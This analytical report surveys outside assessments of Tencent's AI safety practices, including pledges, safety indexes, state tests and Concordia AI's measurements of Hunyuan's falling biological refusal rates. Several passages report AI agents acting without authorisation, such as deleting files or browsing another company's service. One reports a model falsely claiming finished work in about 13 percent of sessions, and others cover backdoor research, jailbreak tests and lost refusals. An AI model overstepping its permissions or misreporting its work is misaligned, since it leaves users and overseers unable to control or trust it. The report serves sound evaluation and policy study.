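# Outside assessments of Tencent's AI safety practices

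## Tencent's safety commitments and how Concordia AI reports them

Tencent, a Chinese technology company based in Shenzhen, runs the messaging app WeChat and develops the Hunyuan family of AI models. IMD, a Swiss business school, dates Hunyuan's debut to September 2023, when Tencent claimed the model could beat ChatGPT on certain benchmarks. Tencent has built its AI into WeChat, the older messaging service QQ and its video platform. In 2024 it launched Yuanbao, a chatbot app for the general public.

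Tencent sells some Hunyuan models as a service and releases others with open weights, which anyone can download, run and modify. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) cites Jack Clark, then head of policy at the US developer Anthropic, who wrote in November 2024 that Hunyuan was by some measures world class and possibly the best open-weight model anywhere. Open release also makes model safety more important, because the downloaded weights do not include the filters Tencent puts around its own app.

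An outsider can judge Tencent's safety work by reading what the company publishes or by testing its models. The results can differ in either direction. For example, a company with careful published principles can still release a model that helps with a nerve agent. People who read documents look for policies, test results and, above all, a safety framework, which is a published plan for testing models for frontier risks and acting on the results. Frontier risks are severe harms from highly capable models, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. People who test models send them harmful requests and measure the refusal rate, which is the share of requests a model declines. They may also use jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer what it would normally refuse. The attack success rate is the share of harmful or adversarial prompts that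 draw an unsafe answer, so lower is safer.

Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that studies AI safety, objected in *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* that companies' accounts of their own testing follow no common standard and that nobody independent verifies them.

### What Chinese law already requires

A Chinese chatbot may refuse a request simply because of the law. A company that wants to offer a generative AI service to the public in China must register with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Registration includes a safety self-assessment, as Ng explains in *AI Policy in China*. Companies had registered at least 117 generative AI products by spring 2024, according to Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024).

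The assessment mostly concerns content safety, meaning whether output follows rules on illegal, offensive or politically prohibited material. Under a February 2024 technical standard, developers were to sample at least 4,000 items from their training data and reach a 96 percent pass rate. The standard also mentioned long-term risks such as deception, self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons, but included no concrete tests for them. Newer standards took effect on 1 November 2025. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which researches Chinese media and official discourse, found that they list 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top, and require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly.

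Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu, Zhipu and DeepSeek must meet the same minimum legal requirements for the chatbots they offer in China. A chatbot's refusal to discuss a banned political subject shows compliance with those requirements. Testing for biological misuse, or publishing the results of any safety test, is better evidence of voluntary effort.

### Concordia AI's reports on Chinese companies

Much of what English-language readers know about safety work inside Chinese AI companies comes through Concordia AI, a certified social enterprise that advises on policy, hosts forums, publishes a newsletter and, more recently, runs its own tests of models. It takes no money from governments or political groups, but it has disclosed consulting fees from unnamed companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, and stated that none of them related to its report. It is also deputy chief expert on the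 safety committee of the AI Industry Alliance, the body behind the pledge that Tencent signed. Both ties are relevant when reading its report, since Concordia AI works with the industry it reports on.

Concordia AI's main publication on the subject is *State of AI Safety in China*. The first edition, published in October 2023, was about 160 pages long, according to *New report on the state of AI safety in China* (2023), a forum post announcing it. Later editions came out in May 2024, in 2025 and in July 2026.

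The 2024 edition covers Tencent only briefly. The most substantial entry is on a report Tencent published in January 2024, which has a full chapter on value alignment, the problem of making a model act in line with human values. The chapter covered the resources OpenAI was giving to "superalignment", its programme for controlling AI more capable than people, and research on how humans could supervise such systems. Alibaba had published a comparable report a month earlier. Concordia AI knew of no earlier major report from a Chinese lab on frontier safety and took the two as a sign of growing understanding. That is a fair reading, but the chapter doesn't describe how Tencent tests Hunyuan.

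The other entries are less substantial. Staff from Tencent and other Chinese and Western companies wrote or reviewed two international standards on security testing for generative AI, released in April 2024. Researchers at WeChat AI, a Tencent unit, worked with Peking University on backdoor attacks, in which an attacker plants a hidden trigger in a model. Their attacks often succeeded against AI agents built for web shopping and tool use.

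Concordia AI also reviewed what developers had disclosed about the safety of particular models, including Zhipu's and DeepSeek's but not Tencent's. The disclosures were limited. Zhipu described training its ChatGLM models on human feedback and defined safety in terms of harmful, toxic or controversial content. DeepSeek said its ultimate goal for DeepSeek-V2 was alignment with human values but reported no safety benchmark. Concordia AI also cited an article by Baidu's safety team on red-teaming, the practice of attacking one's own model to find its failures, which the team treated mainly as a content matter. Concordia AI concluded that companies' internal ethics and governance practices remained "largely a black box".

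More recently, between May and October 2026, no headline in Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, mentioned Tencent. The headlines did cover four of its competitors: they mentioned a new safety department at ByteDance, DeepSeek's work against agents that game their training goals, a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, and limits on the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi model. Headlines are a crude measure, however, and a company can do good work without making news.

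### The 2024 pledge and its successors

Tencent made its clearest public promise on 24 December 2024, when 17 companies, including Tencent, endorsed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The alliance is an industry body under government oversight. Its secretariat is at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank under the industry ministry. Tencent signed through its subsidiary Shenzhen Tencent Computer Systems. The other signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, Zhipu, DeepSeek, Huawei and a ByteDance subsidiary.

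The signatories made six promises:

- to appoint a leader and a team responsible for AI safety, set "realistic safety risk baselines" and take suitable precautions with open-source releases
- to have specialists red-team each model before its release or update
- to guard training data against tampering and protect users' data
- to test their computing infrastructure for security holes and prepare for incidents
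- to tell the public what their models can do, where they fail and what risks they carry
- to research the safety of newer applications, such as AI agents and robots, and share the findings

The promises on open-source precautions and testing before release matter most for Tencent because it releases open weights. But the text includes no deadline, pass mark or penalty.

The Chinese commitments were almost certainly modelled on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies from several countries made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit, although the organisers had approached others beforehand. Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, compared the documents and found similar promises on red-teaming, transparency and internal organisation, sometimes in identical words. He also found that they differed greatly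 on dangerous capabilities. In Seoul, companies promised to define thresholds for these capabilities and to decide in advance what they would do if a model crossed one. The Chinese signatories promised nothing so specific on thresholds, though they promised more on data security, infrastructure and open source. Singer suggests that the Chinese government saw red lines as too restrictive because it wanted AI to lift the economy.

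The Chinese text commits signatories to tests that focus on a model's general reasoning and its reliability in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. It does not mention biological or chemical weapons, so a company could keep every promise in it without testing whether its model helps someone make a pathogen. Its closest reference to loss of control is a promise to study "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots. Overall, the text follows the Seoul commitments closely on procedure but much less closely on frontier risk.

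CAICT asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on their safety teams and test datasets, and pointed them to the safety frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic as examples, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). In July 2025, CnAISDA restated the commitments at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in its *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of universities, state-backed labs and think tanks that presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The new version adds a seventh commitment, on international cooperation. It is also stronger on misuse, because it includes a promise to assess and prevent the misuse of AI in high-risk settings. This fits with concerns raised at the conference, where the head of a state-affiliated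 think tank warned about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. But the new version drops the earlier line about uncontrollable elements in agents and robots, so it is, if anything, weaker on loss of control.

The published text doesn't show whether Tencent signed, because it lists only the network's members, as initiators, and no companies. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) wrote in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that DeepSeek and some other key players were conspicuously absent from this second round, but they didn't say whether Tencent took part. A reader replied under the article that there had been nothing to sign, because the so-called second round was a plan for future work, and that DeepSeek and other large companies had just disclosed how they were carrying out the original pledge. The reader's account is plausible,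 since the text names no companies. Unless companies signed separately, the absence of DeepSeek and Tencent is weak evidence of their attitudes.

It is just as unclear whether Tencent signed a later pledge. In early February 2026, the alliance led 13 Chinese companies in signing commitments on the safety of AI agents. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* gives the number of signatories but not their names.

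At least 12 AI companies had a safety framework by November 2025, and the number had more than doubled within the year, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Tencent's website has a page of five responsible AI principles. In the most relevant one, Tencent says it identifies and handles risks in development, deployment and operation, partly by "setting safety red lines", but it does not define those lines. A safety framework would specify which capabilities count as dangerous, how the company tests for them and what happens to a release when a model has them. The five principles contain none of this, so they are not a safety framework, though Tencent may have a fuller plan elsewhere, either public or internal.

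### How analysts read the promises

Singer is the most hopeful about the 2024 pledge, which he sees as showing a "surprising consensus" between Chinese and US developers. Besides the similar wording, he points to China's habit of launching a domestic version of an international idea shortly before joining the international one. In 2023, it announced its own global AI governance initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety. The alliance's recommendations and an industry pledge from 2019 and 2020 also contributed to China's legal rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If that happens again, Tencent's voluntary promises of 2024 could become legal obligations. Concordia AI called the pledge the strongest collective position on safety that Chinese industry had taken, but noted that nothing in it was binding.

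Nine months later, Karson Elmgren, Oliver Guest and Singer focused on whether companies had kept their commitments, not just signed them. They described compliance with the Seoul commitments as patchy worldwide and found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them. Outsiders learn little more from state-backed testing. CAICT runs a safety benchmark, which it extended in February 2026 to cover deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse, but Concordia AI notes that it has published the results in anonymized form. If CAICT has tested Hunyuan, the public cannot tell which score belongs to it.

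*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), on the World AI Conference of July 2026, gives a more sceptical view. It reports that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation, not a research priority. Contacts close to the regulators described safety in practice as security and control of information. Chemical and biological misuse got comparatively little attention, and loss of control was largely missing from the labs' priorities. This matches the emphasis of the registration rules, but it comes from unattributed conversations and describes the sector, not Tencent. Some of those conversations also served the companies' interests. Several people argued that US chip export limits harm safety by leaving labs less computing power for tests, while Tencent and Alibaba were lobbying to be removed from US government restriction lists.

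Colville doubts that the two sides mean the same thing by "safety". The Chinese term covers both safety and security, and ten of the 17 companies behind the 2024 pledge also had input into the standards that put core socialist values first, though he does not name the ten. He thinks that when signatories promise to red-team their models, they also have those political tests in mind. This reading goes a little far if applied to the whole pledge, because many of the 31 risks concern ordinary harms to users, and the promises on data and infrastructure have no obvious political content. His small experiment is stronger evidence. He asked models from Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programmes. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named none and praised government policy instead, while Alibaba's named some and added government-sponsored ones. The evasive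 answers were the safe ones according to the sample questions that accompany the Chinese standards. Colville did not try the question on Hunyuan.

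## Company safety indexes and Tencent's absence from them

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), perhaps the best-known ranking of AI companies on safety, doesn't cover Tencent. The Institute is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from new technology, and it publishes the Index twice a year, partly to put reputational pressure on companies. The Summer 2026 edition came out in July and grades nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral, and three Chinese developers, Z.ai (Zhipu's newer name), Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek.

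### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute compares the companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Each indicator covers a narrow subject, such as whether a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities, pays outsiders to find flaws or publishes a whistleblowing policy. Staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and press reports. They also emailed the companies a 35-question survey, which five of the nine answered. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to respond.

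Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing, then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in every domain they were assigned to review. The Institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores into an overall score on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). Anthropic scored highest, with only 2.66, a C+.

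The experts decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. Filling in the same sheet of facts for Tencent would therefore not produce a grade, because the grade also depends on judgements that the panel never made about the company.

### Why Tencent has no grade

The Future of Life Institute chose companies mainly by how capable their models were, using the 11 April 2026 leaderboard from Arena, a company that ranks AI models largely by users' votes. It also considered whether a company was still investing in frontier models, and it wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It gave an advantage to companies that had qualified for the previous edition. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time, but the Institute kept it for one more edition because DeepSeek had continued to invest in research.

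The index omits both Tencent and Baidu. The selection rules do not mention Tencent, but it was most likely left out because its models ranked too low in April. It was not in the previous edition, so it had no place to keep, and with three Chinese companies already included, the regional rule gave no reason to add a fourth.

Tencent's absence is therefore not a judgment of its safety practices. Choosing companies by capability makes sense for frontier risk, since the most capable models could do the most damage, but less so for everyday harms, where the number of users matters more. WeChat has more than a billion users.

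### How the Chinese companies scored

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, with scores only 0.01 apart, and DeepSeek received an F. In the previous edition, Z.ai and DeepSeek had each received a D and Alibaba Cloud a D-. Two companies outside China, xAI and Mistral, also failed.

| Domain (number of indicators) | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (6) | F | F | F | C+ |
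| Current harms (9) | C- | C- | D- | B- |
| Safety frameworks (4) | D- | D- | F | B- |
| Existential safety (4) | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability (4) | F | D- | F | B |
| Information sharing (10) | D | D | D- | B+ |
| Overall | D- (0.88) | D- (0.87) | F (0.47) | C+ (2.66) |

The three companies did worst on risk assessment and existential safety. Risk assessment covers tests a company has run on its flagship models, and reviewers found almost nothing to assess. Existential safety covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Reviewers called leaving this entirely to government guidance "complete passivity".

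All three companies scored best on current harms, though for DeepSeek it tied for best. This domain includes results on public safety benchmarks, where Alibaba Cloud did better than reviewers expected and DeepSeek did poorly. Reviewers also credited Alibaba Cloud for disclosing its models' tendency to misbehave and for how it handled an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission.

None of the three had published a safety framework. They got some credit for signing safety commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as generic, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a little more for having dedicated safety teams. On governance, reviewers found no clear whistleblowing channel at any of them and cited a case of retaliation against a whistleblower at Alibaba. On information sharing, none had published its system prompts (the standing instructions given to a chatbot) or a specification of how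 its models should behave.

### What outsiders could check for Tencent

Some indicators can be scored using only a published document or a list of signatories. On safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments, Tencent's public record looks much like Alibaba's or DeepSeek's.

On 4 November 2026, five months after the Index stopped collecting evidence, Tencent released Hy4, a new Hunyuan model. Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026) reports that Tencent limited the model's cybersecurity training data to "defensive" content. *Китайські техногіганти «роззброюють» ШІ* (2026), a fuller account of the Reuters story from the Ukrainian technology site InternetUA, adds that Tencent left out material on building hacking tools, breaking into systems and probing them for weaknesses. Tencent's own security staff then tested the model and found no sign of a heightened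 hacking risk. They also concluded that it would not make harmful biological experiments much easier.

*Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026) presents the data limits as a precaution against both cyberattacks and harmful biological research. But removing hacking material would do little to prevent harmful biological research, so the tests matter more for that risk.

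The Index's risk assessment section covers tests of this kind, and all three Chinese companies got an F in it. Tencent promised to publish the results with the model's weights. The value of such a report depends on how hard the testers tried to draw out dangerous abilities, which is a separate indicator in the Index. The tests would not count as external testing because Tencent's own staff ran them.

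The Index also has an indicator on safety incidents and how companies respond to them. In October 2026, Tencent disclosed that AI agents it was using to test other companies' models had behaved unpredictably. While browsing the web, agents linked to Tencent Cloud had looked up information on Amap, an Alibaba service. InternetUA reports that Tencent stressed its Hunyuan models were not responsible, and that an internal review found no evidence of deliberate targeting or coordination. Tencent promised tighter control of agents' internet access and closer monitoring. It deserves credit for disclosing the incident, but this account of what happened comes from Tencent itself.

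Anyone can run safety benchmarks on an open-weight Hunyuan model without Tencent's cooperation. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes an index for which the firm runs open-weight models on its own machines, without added safety filters, and measures how often they refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Open weights make another indicator harder to satisfy, because a developer has little control over users who retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards. Other indicators, such as how a company monitors the models its staff use, are hard to judge unless the company answers a survey.

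The research firm SemiAnalysis also included Tencent in a study of how often nine Chinese developers publish safety results. The firm reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The researchers could match a published safety result to the specific model for only 31 of them, and nine of those had a result at or before launch. They found no safety disclosure for 813. These totals cover all nine companies, so Tencent may account for several of the 31 or for none. The companies may also have run tests without publishing the results.

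### Are such indexes fair to Chinese companies?

One objection to the Index is that it rewards companies for publishing in English and making voluntary promises. A Chinese developer that files a safety assessment with its regulator leaves less for outsiders to read than a US developer that posts a framework on its website. Half of the ten information-sharing indicators concern voluntary cooperation, including answering the Future of Life Institute's own survey and reporting to a G7 process, although China is not in the G7. Six of the seven reviewers work in North America or Britain. The Institute admits that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice using public evidence.

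It responded by briefing the reviewers on Chinese regulation. The briefing explains how binding each type of rule is, from national laws, with fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of turnover, to drafts that carry no penalty. It also suggests that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary commitments partly because their government expects different things of them. Reviewers received a summary of the relevant rules for each domain and decided for themselves how much to take them into account.

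The briefing on Chinese law answers the objection about voluntary promises better than the one about language, since it does not help reviewers find or read a company's Chinese documents. The first objection is weaker for frontier risks because, according to the briefing, no binding national rule or standard in China explicitly addresses them, so a company could not have been testing for them under a legal duty instead of a voluntary promise. The F grades for risk assessment therefore seem fair as a judgement of what the companies have made public, but the grades for information sharing are easier to dispute.

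### The state-backed tests of July 2025

Tencent is also missing from a Chinese set of safety tests, so Western selection rules do not seem to fully explain its absence. In July 2025, CAICT, the state think tank behind the industry pledge that Tencent signed, published results for 15 models, of which nine came from Alibaba, four from Zhipu, two from DeepSeek and none from Tencent. CAICT rated one model a controllable risk, three low, nine medium and two high, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of political scientist Jeff Ding's ChinAI newsletter. Ding describes the tests as assessments of coding models, so the ratings do not cover every kind of harm.

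CAICT anonymises most of its results. For example, it reported that attacks designed to draw out harmful content increased such output by 200 percent in a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025, but it did not name the model.

CAICT invited companies to register for its 2026 round, with tests in June and July and certificates afterwards. Because registration is voluntary, a company may be missing only because it did not apply. In July 2026 the authorities also began building a new safety benchmark for concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*).

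### Rankings that include Tencent

Tencent does appear in the 2025 index from Ranking Digital Rights, a programme that scores technology companies on how well their published policies protect users. The index covers 14 companies and 43 services, and its *Executive Summary* (2025) lists three areas of assessment: corporate governance, freedom of expression and privacy. Tencent came eleventh with 30 percent, behind Alibaba and Baidu, which tied for ninth with 33 percent. No company scored above 50 percent.

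The three Chinese companies had improved more than any others since 2022, mainly because they disclosed more about governance. Global Voices' *Global digital rights report reveals unexpected boost in transparency* (2025) mentions Tencent's pledge to uphold the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and its three-tier system for overseeing environmental, social and governance issues. Ranking Digital Rights' *Score changes since 2022* (2025) attributes the improvement largely to China's regulatory crackdown on technology companies and to pressure from international investors. The World Benchmarking Alliance (2025), which now runs the programme, cautioned that the new policies' practical effect remained unclear.

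Tencent disclosed more than Alibaba about protecting users' privacy, according to *Alibaba Group Holding Limited*, Ranking Digital Rights' scorecard for Alibaba. Alibaba was far more open about its algorithms. Altiorem's *Ranking digital rights*, a summary of the index, gives Alibaba 36 percent for algorithmic transparency and Tencent 8 percent, tied for last with Apple, Amazon and Samsung. Ranking Digital Rights (2022) had already urged Tencent to publish policies on how it develops and uses algorithms.

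Even that low score reveals little about Hunyuan, because the researchers did not assess it or Yuanbao. They assessed QZone, QQ, WeChat and Tencent Cloud, using policies in force on 1 August 2024. A company could score well by explaining how it recommends posts and handles personal data, even if its AI model gave detailed help with a biological weapon. The effect of Chinese law on scores is a problem here too. Xue reported in *Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent rank low in protecting digital rights* that Ranking Digital Rights, in an earlier edition, wrote that state internet control had "inescapable consequences" for Chinese companies.

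A newer ranking does cover a Hunyuan model. In October 2026 Arena, whose leaderboard helped decide which companies the Future of Life Institute graded, launched an Alignment Index based on more than 90,000 real user sessions with AI agents. Hy4 Preview, an early version of Hy4, scored 78.5, placing fifth of 27 models and first among Chinese ones, according to *坐在马化腾身旁的姚顺雨，拿到中国第一* (2026), a Chinese technology column from DoNews. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol led with 87.9.

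Arena counted three kinds of failure. Hy4 Preview took actions the user had not authorised, such as deleting files, in 1.47 percent of sessions, the lowest rate for any Chinese developer. It wrongly attributed statements or intentions to the user in 6.44 percent of sessions. In 13.24 percent of sessions, it claimed to have finished work that it had not, compared with an average of about 10 percent across models and 2.34 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol.

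The DoNews column is favourable to Tencent and credits the result to Yao Shunyu, who leads Hunyuan's development, but concedes that Arena's method is still unproven. Unauthorised action is somewhat relevant to loss of control, because an agent that exceeds its instructions is harder to supervise. But the three failure rates measure how an agent treats the person it works for, not whether it would refuse a user who asked for help with a weapon.

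## Concordia AI's model tests and the fall in Hunyuan's biological refusals

Concordia AI has tested whether Hunyuan refuses dangerous requests. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform covers models from 15 developers, including Tencent, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, in four domains: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. It runs the same tests on every developer's models, so the results can be compared.

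### How the platform scores a model

In each domain, Concordia AI gives a model a Capability Score, for how well it handles tasks that could contribute to severe harm, and a Safety Score, for how reliably it refuses or otherwise behaves safely. It combines the two into a Risk Index, which rises with capability and falls with safety. A company's Risk Index can therefore rise because its new model performs better on biology tasks than the old one or because it refuses less often.

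Concordia AI also identifies the models with the worst combinations of the two scores, which it calls the Risk Pareto Frontier. A model is on the frontier if no other model has both a higher capability score and a lower safety score. In the first edition, which covers the third quarter of 2025, most models on the frontier were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They were far more capable than other models but about as safe.

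The capability tests include WMDP-Cyber, a quiz on knowledge useful in cyberattacks, and BioLP-Bench, a practical problem in which a model must find what has gone wrong in a laboratory protocol. The best score on WMDP-Cyber rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year. Four models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, beat human experts on BioLP-Bench.

The main safety tests, with the first edition's results for all developers together, were:

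| Test | What a safe model does | Results in the first edition |
|---|---|---|
| SciKnowEval (biology) | Refuses harmful biology questions | 40% of models refused over 80% of them; 35% refused fewer than half |
| SOSBench-Bio | Refuses a separate set of harmful biology questions | 15% of models refused over 80%; 35% refused under 20% |
| SOSBench-Chem | Refuses harmful chemistry questions | 30% of models refused over 80%; 25% refused under 40% |
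| StrongReject | Resists 31 jailbreak methods | 40% of models scored above 80; 20% scored below 60 |
| MASK | Stays honest, even under pressure to lie | Four models scored above 80; 30% scored below 50 |

Only the GPT and Claude families stayed above 80 on the jailbreak test throughout, so Hunyuan and every other Chinese family scored 80 or lower at least once. Concordia AI treats honesty as an early warning sign for loss of control, because a dishonest model may misrepresent what it can do. Its headline findings did not include Hunyuan's individual score on either the jailbreak or the honesty test.

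### Hunyuan's results since 2025

The first edition found that risk had reached record levels in all four domains. Over the previous year, the highest Risk Index had risen by 38 percent in biology, 50 percent in loss of control, 31 percent in cyber offence and 17 percent in chemistry.

Concordia AI singled out Hunyuan for a steep rise in biological risk. Risk stayed low in every domain for the GPT and Claude families. For DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and the models of MiniMax, another Chinese developer, risk in cyber offence, biology and chemistry rose early and then fell. Concordia AI did not mention Zhipu or Baidu in this comparison.

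Weak safeguards probably contributed to the rise in Hunyuan's Risk Index. Greater knowledge of biology does not seem enough to explain it, because the GPT family's index stayed low even though OpenAI's models were among the best on the biology tests. GPT-5 had the top model score for understanding DNA and protein sequences, 71.5 against 79 for human experts.

Concordia AI has released two major updates since. Its report for the first quarter of 2026, published on 29 May, had the headline finding that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated. On 19 July it launched version 2.0 of the platform at the World AI Conference in Shanghai and announced that risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. Neither headline names Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu, Zhipu or DeepSeek. The improvement reported in May may well include Hunyuan, but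 an industry-wide trend is weak evidence about one company, especially one that had been moving in the opposite direction. The increase reported in July is also hard to interpret, because a major new version may change the tests or the scoring.

### The fall from 98 to 6 percent

In *Red Lines*, a US report that uses Concordia AI's data, Remler (2026) wrote that Hunyuan's refusal rate on a set of harmful biology questions dropped from 98 percent to 6 percent in later releases.

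Daniel Remler is a senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and previously worked on AI policy at the US State Department. His report, published in June 2026, argues that Chinese AI threatens US national security. He wants the US government to publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. He found similar falls at two other Chinese developers:

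| Developer (models) | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Unrefused per 100, before | Unrefused per 100, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent (Hunyuan) | 98% | 6% | 2 | 94 |
| ByteDance (Doubao) | 96% | 7% | 4 | 93 |
| MiniMax | 34% | under 1% | 66 | over 99 |

MiniMax's refusal rate had less room to fall, since its earlier model refused only about one in three questions. Tencent's and ByteDance's models each went from refusing nearly all the questions to refusing almost none. Both companies had evidently found some way to block these questions before, so lack of know-how doesn't explain the later failure.

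Remler cites the biology page of Concordia AI's platform for all three falls and says he consulted it on 3 April 2026. He doesn't name the two Hunyuan models or give their release dates. Concordia AI must have tested both by 3 April, so neither can be Hy4, which wasn't released until November. If the drop in refusals helped cause the steep rise in the first edition, the later model was probably released by about the end of September 2025. Remler blames the falls on the move to reasoning models, which suggests that the earlier Hunyuan model answered directly and the later one reasoned first.

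The questions come from SciKnowEval, a test of scientific knowledge with a safety section. That section has about 4,300 items across four scientific fields and ten tasks, according to *SafeSci* (2026), which introduces a newer test of the same kind. Only one of the tasks covers harmful biology questions. The fall is too large to dismiss as noise, but it was measured on one set of questions. Remler gives no Hunyuan figure for the other biology test, SOSBench-Bio.

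His report is also inconsistent about which companies it covers. The summary lists seven leading developers: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. The body lists ByteDance instead of Baidu. The body is more likely to be right, since the biology results cover ByteDance's Doubao models and no Baidu model.

Remler's results for Tencent's other competitors are less comparable. He lists Alibaba's Qwen3 among the models with high refusal rates on harmful biology questions but gives no percentage. His refusal result for DeepSeek is about cyberattacks, where DeepSeek-R1 refused harmful requests less than half as often as OpenAI's GPT-4o or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. For Zhipu, he reports only capabilities, finding that GLM-4.7 could do straightforward security testing but needed human guidance for attacks with several steps. These results don't show how Zhipu's or DeepSeek's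 models would have responded to the questions that Hunyuan stopped refusing.

### Has Hunyuan recovered?

Remler cites Qwen3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking as examples of models with high refusal rates. Neither is from Tencent, ByteDance or MiniMax, and he reports no recovery in Hunyuan's refusal rate.

Tencent's statements about Hy4 don't show how often it refuses harmful biological questions. The company's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, warned in November 2026 that AI would soon reach a critical threshold in biology and could make bioweapons and new pandemics more likely, according to BigGo Finance's *Tencent AI Chief* (2026). Tencent put Hy4's biological capabilities well below high-risk thresholds. If that is right, Hy4 is less dangerous than a stronger model with the same safeguards. But capability is only half of the Risk Index, and Hy4 could be well below the threshold and still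 answer 94 of 100 harmful questions.

DeepSeek has gone further by paying for an outside assessment, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, published in November 2026. Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome. These terms are sensible, and a similar assessment of Hy4 would be more convincing than tests by Tencent's own staff. Still, Concordia AI now takes money from a company that its platform compares with Tencent.

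### Did public benchmarks bring refusals back?

Remler writes that refusal rates "recovered only after public benchmarks exposed the collapse", and concludes that Chinese developers add safeguards to match published scores instead of building them in from the start. He cites no source for the timing of the recovery.

The timing of Concordia AI's first edition fits the claim poorly. When it came out, the biological Risk Indices of DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax were already falling from their peaks. The companies are unlikely to have made their models worse at biology, so better safeguards are the most likely reason. Concordia AI's platform can't have prompted the change, because it had not yet published any results. Another public test might have, since SciKnowEval dates from 2024 and anyone could have run it on a new model, but Remler names no earlier publication that exposed the problem.

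The timing is more favourable to him for Kimi K2 Thinking, which he places in late 2025. Concordia AI's first edition included Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September, so Moonshot would have had at most three months to react, which may be enough. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes an early variant of an OpenAI model that rarely refused requests for help with evading screening when OpenAI's separate biological filters were off. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October 2026 and received updated versions on 6 November. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request. So a developer can restore refusals quickly once an outsider finds a gap. The case also shows that Chinese companies aren't the only ones whose models lose refusals between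 versions.

Hunyuan should be the best test of Remler's theory that Chinese developers add safeguards to match published scores. Concordia AI had publicly named the model for its steep rise in biological risk, which under the theory gave Tencent a strong reason to add safeguards. But when Remler consulted the platform in April 2026, he found that Hunyuan's biological refusal rate had fallen to 6 percent, and he reported no recovery. Either Tencent did not respond to the publicity, which would count against the theory as a general account of Chinese developers, or it had no newer model on the platform by then, which would leave the theory untested for Tencent.

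The May 2026 results are a further problem for Remler's argument. Concordia AI's first edition had reported poor honesty scores as well as poor refusal rates. If public scores were driving developers' safety work, loss-of-control safety should have improved too, but it stagnated. Remler could reply, probably correctly, that it is easier to teach a model to refuse than to be honest.

Developers may have had other reasons to improve, such as problems found in their own tests or raised privately by regulators. Some models may also have learned to refuse by accident. Remler accuses Chinese developers of training their models on the outputs of US models, and a model trained on refusals would tend to learn them. Nothing published so far shows how much each of these explanations contributed. The most useful evidence would be dated refusal rates for each release on questions the developers had never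 seen. A model that had only learned a public test would refuse those questions much less often than the familiar ones.

In the first edition, 40 percent of models refused over 80 percent of the SciKnowEval questions, but only 15 percent did so on SOSBench-Bio. Developers may have prepared for SciKnowEval, or the SOSBench-Bio questions may be harder to recognise as harmful.

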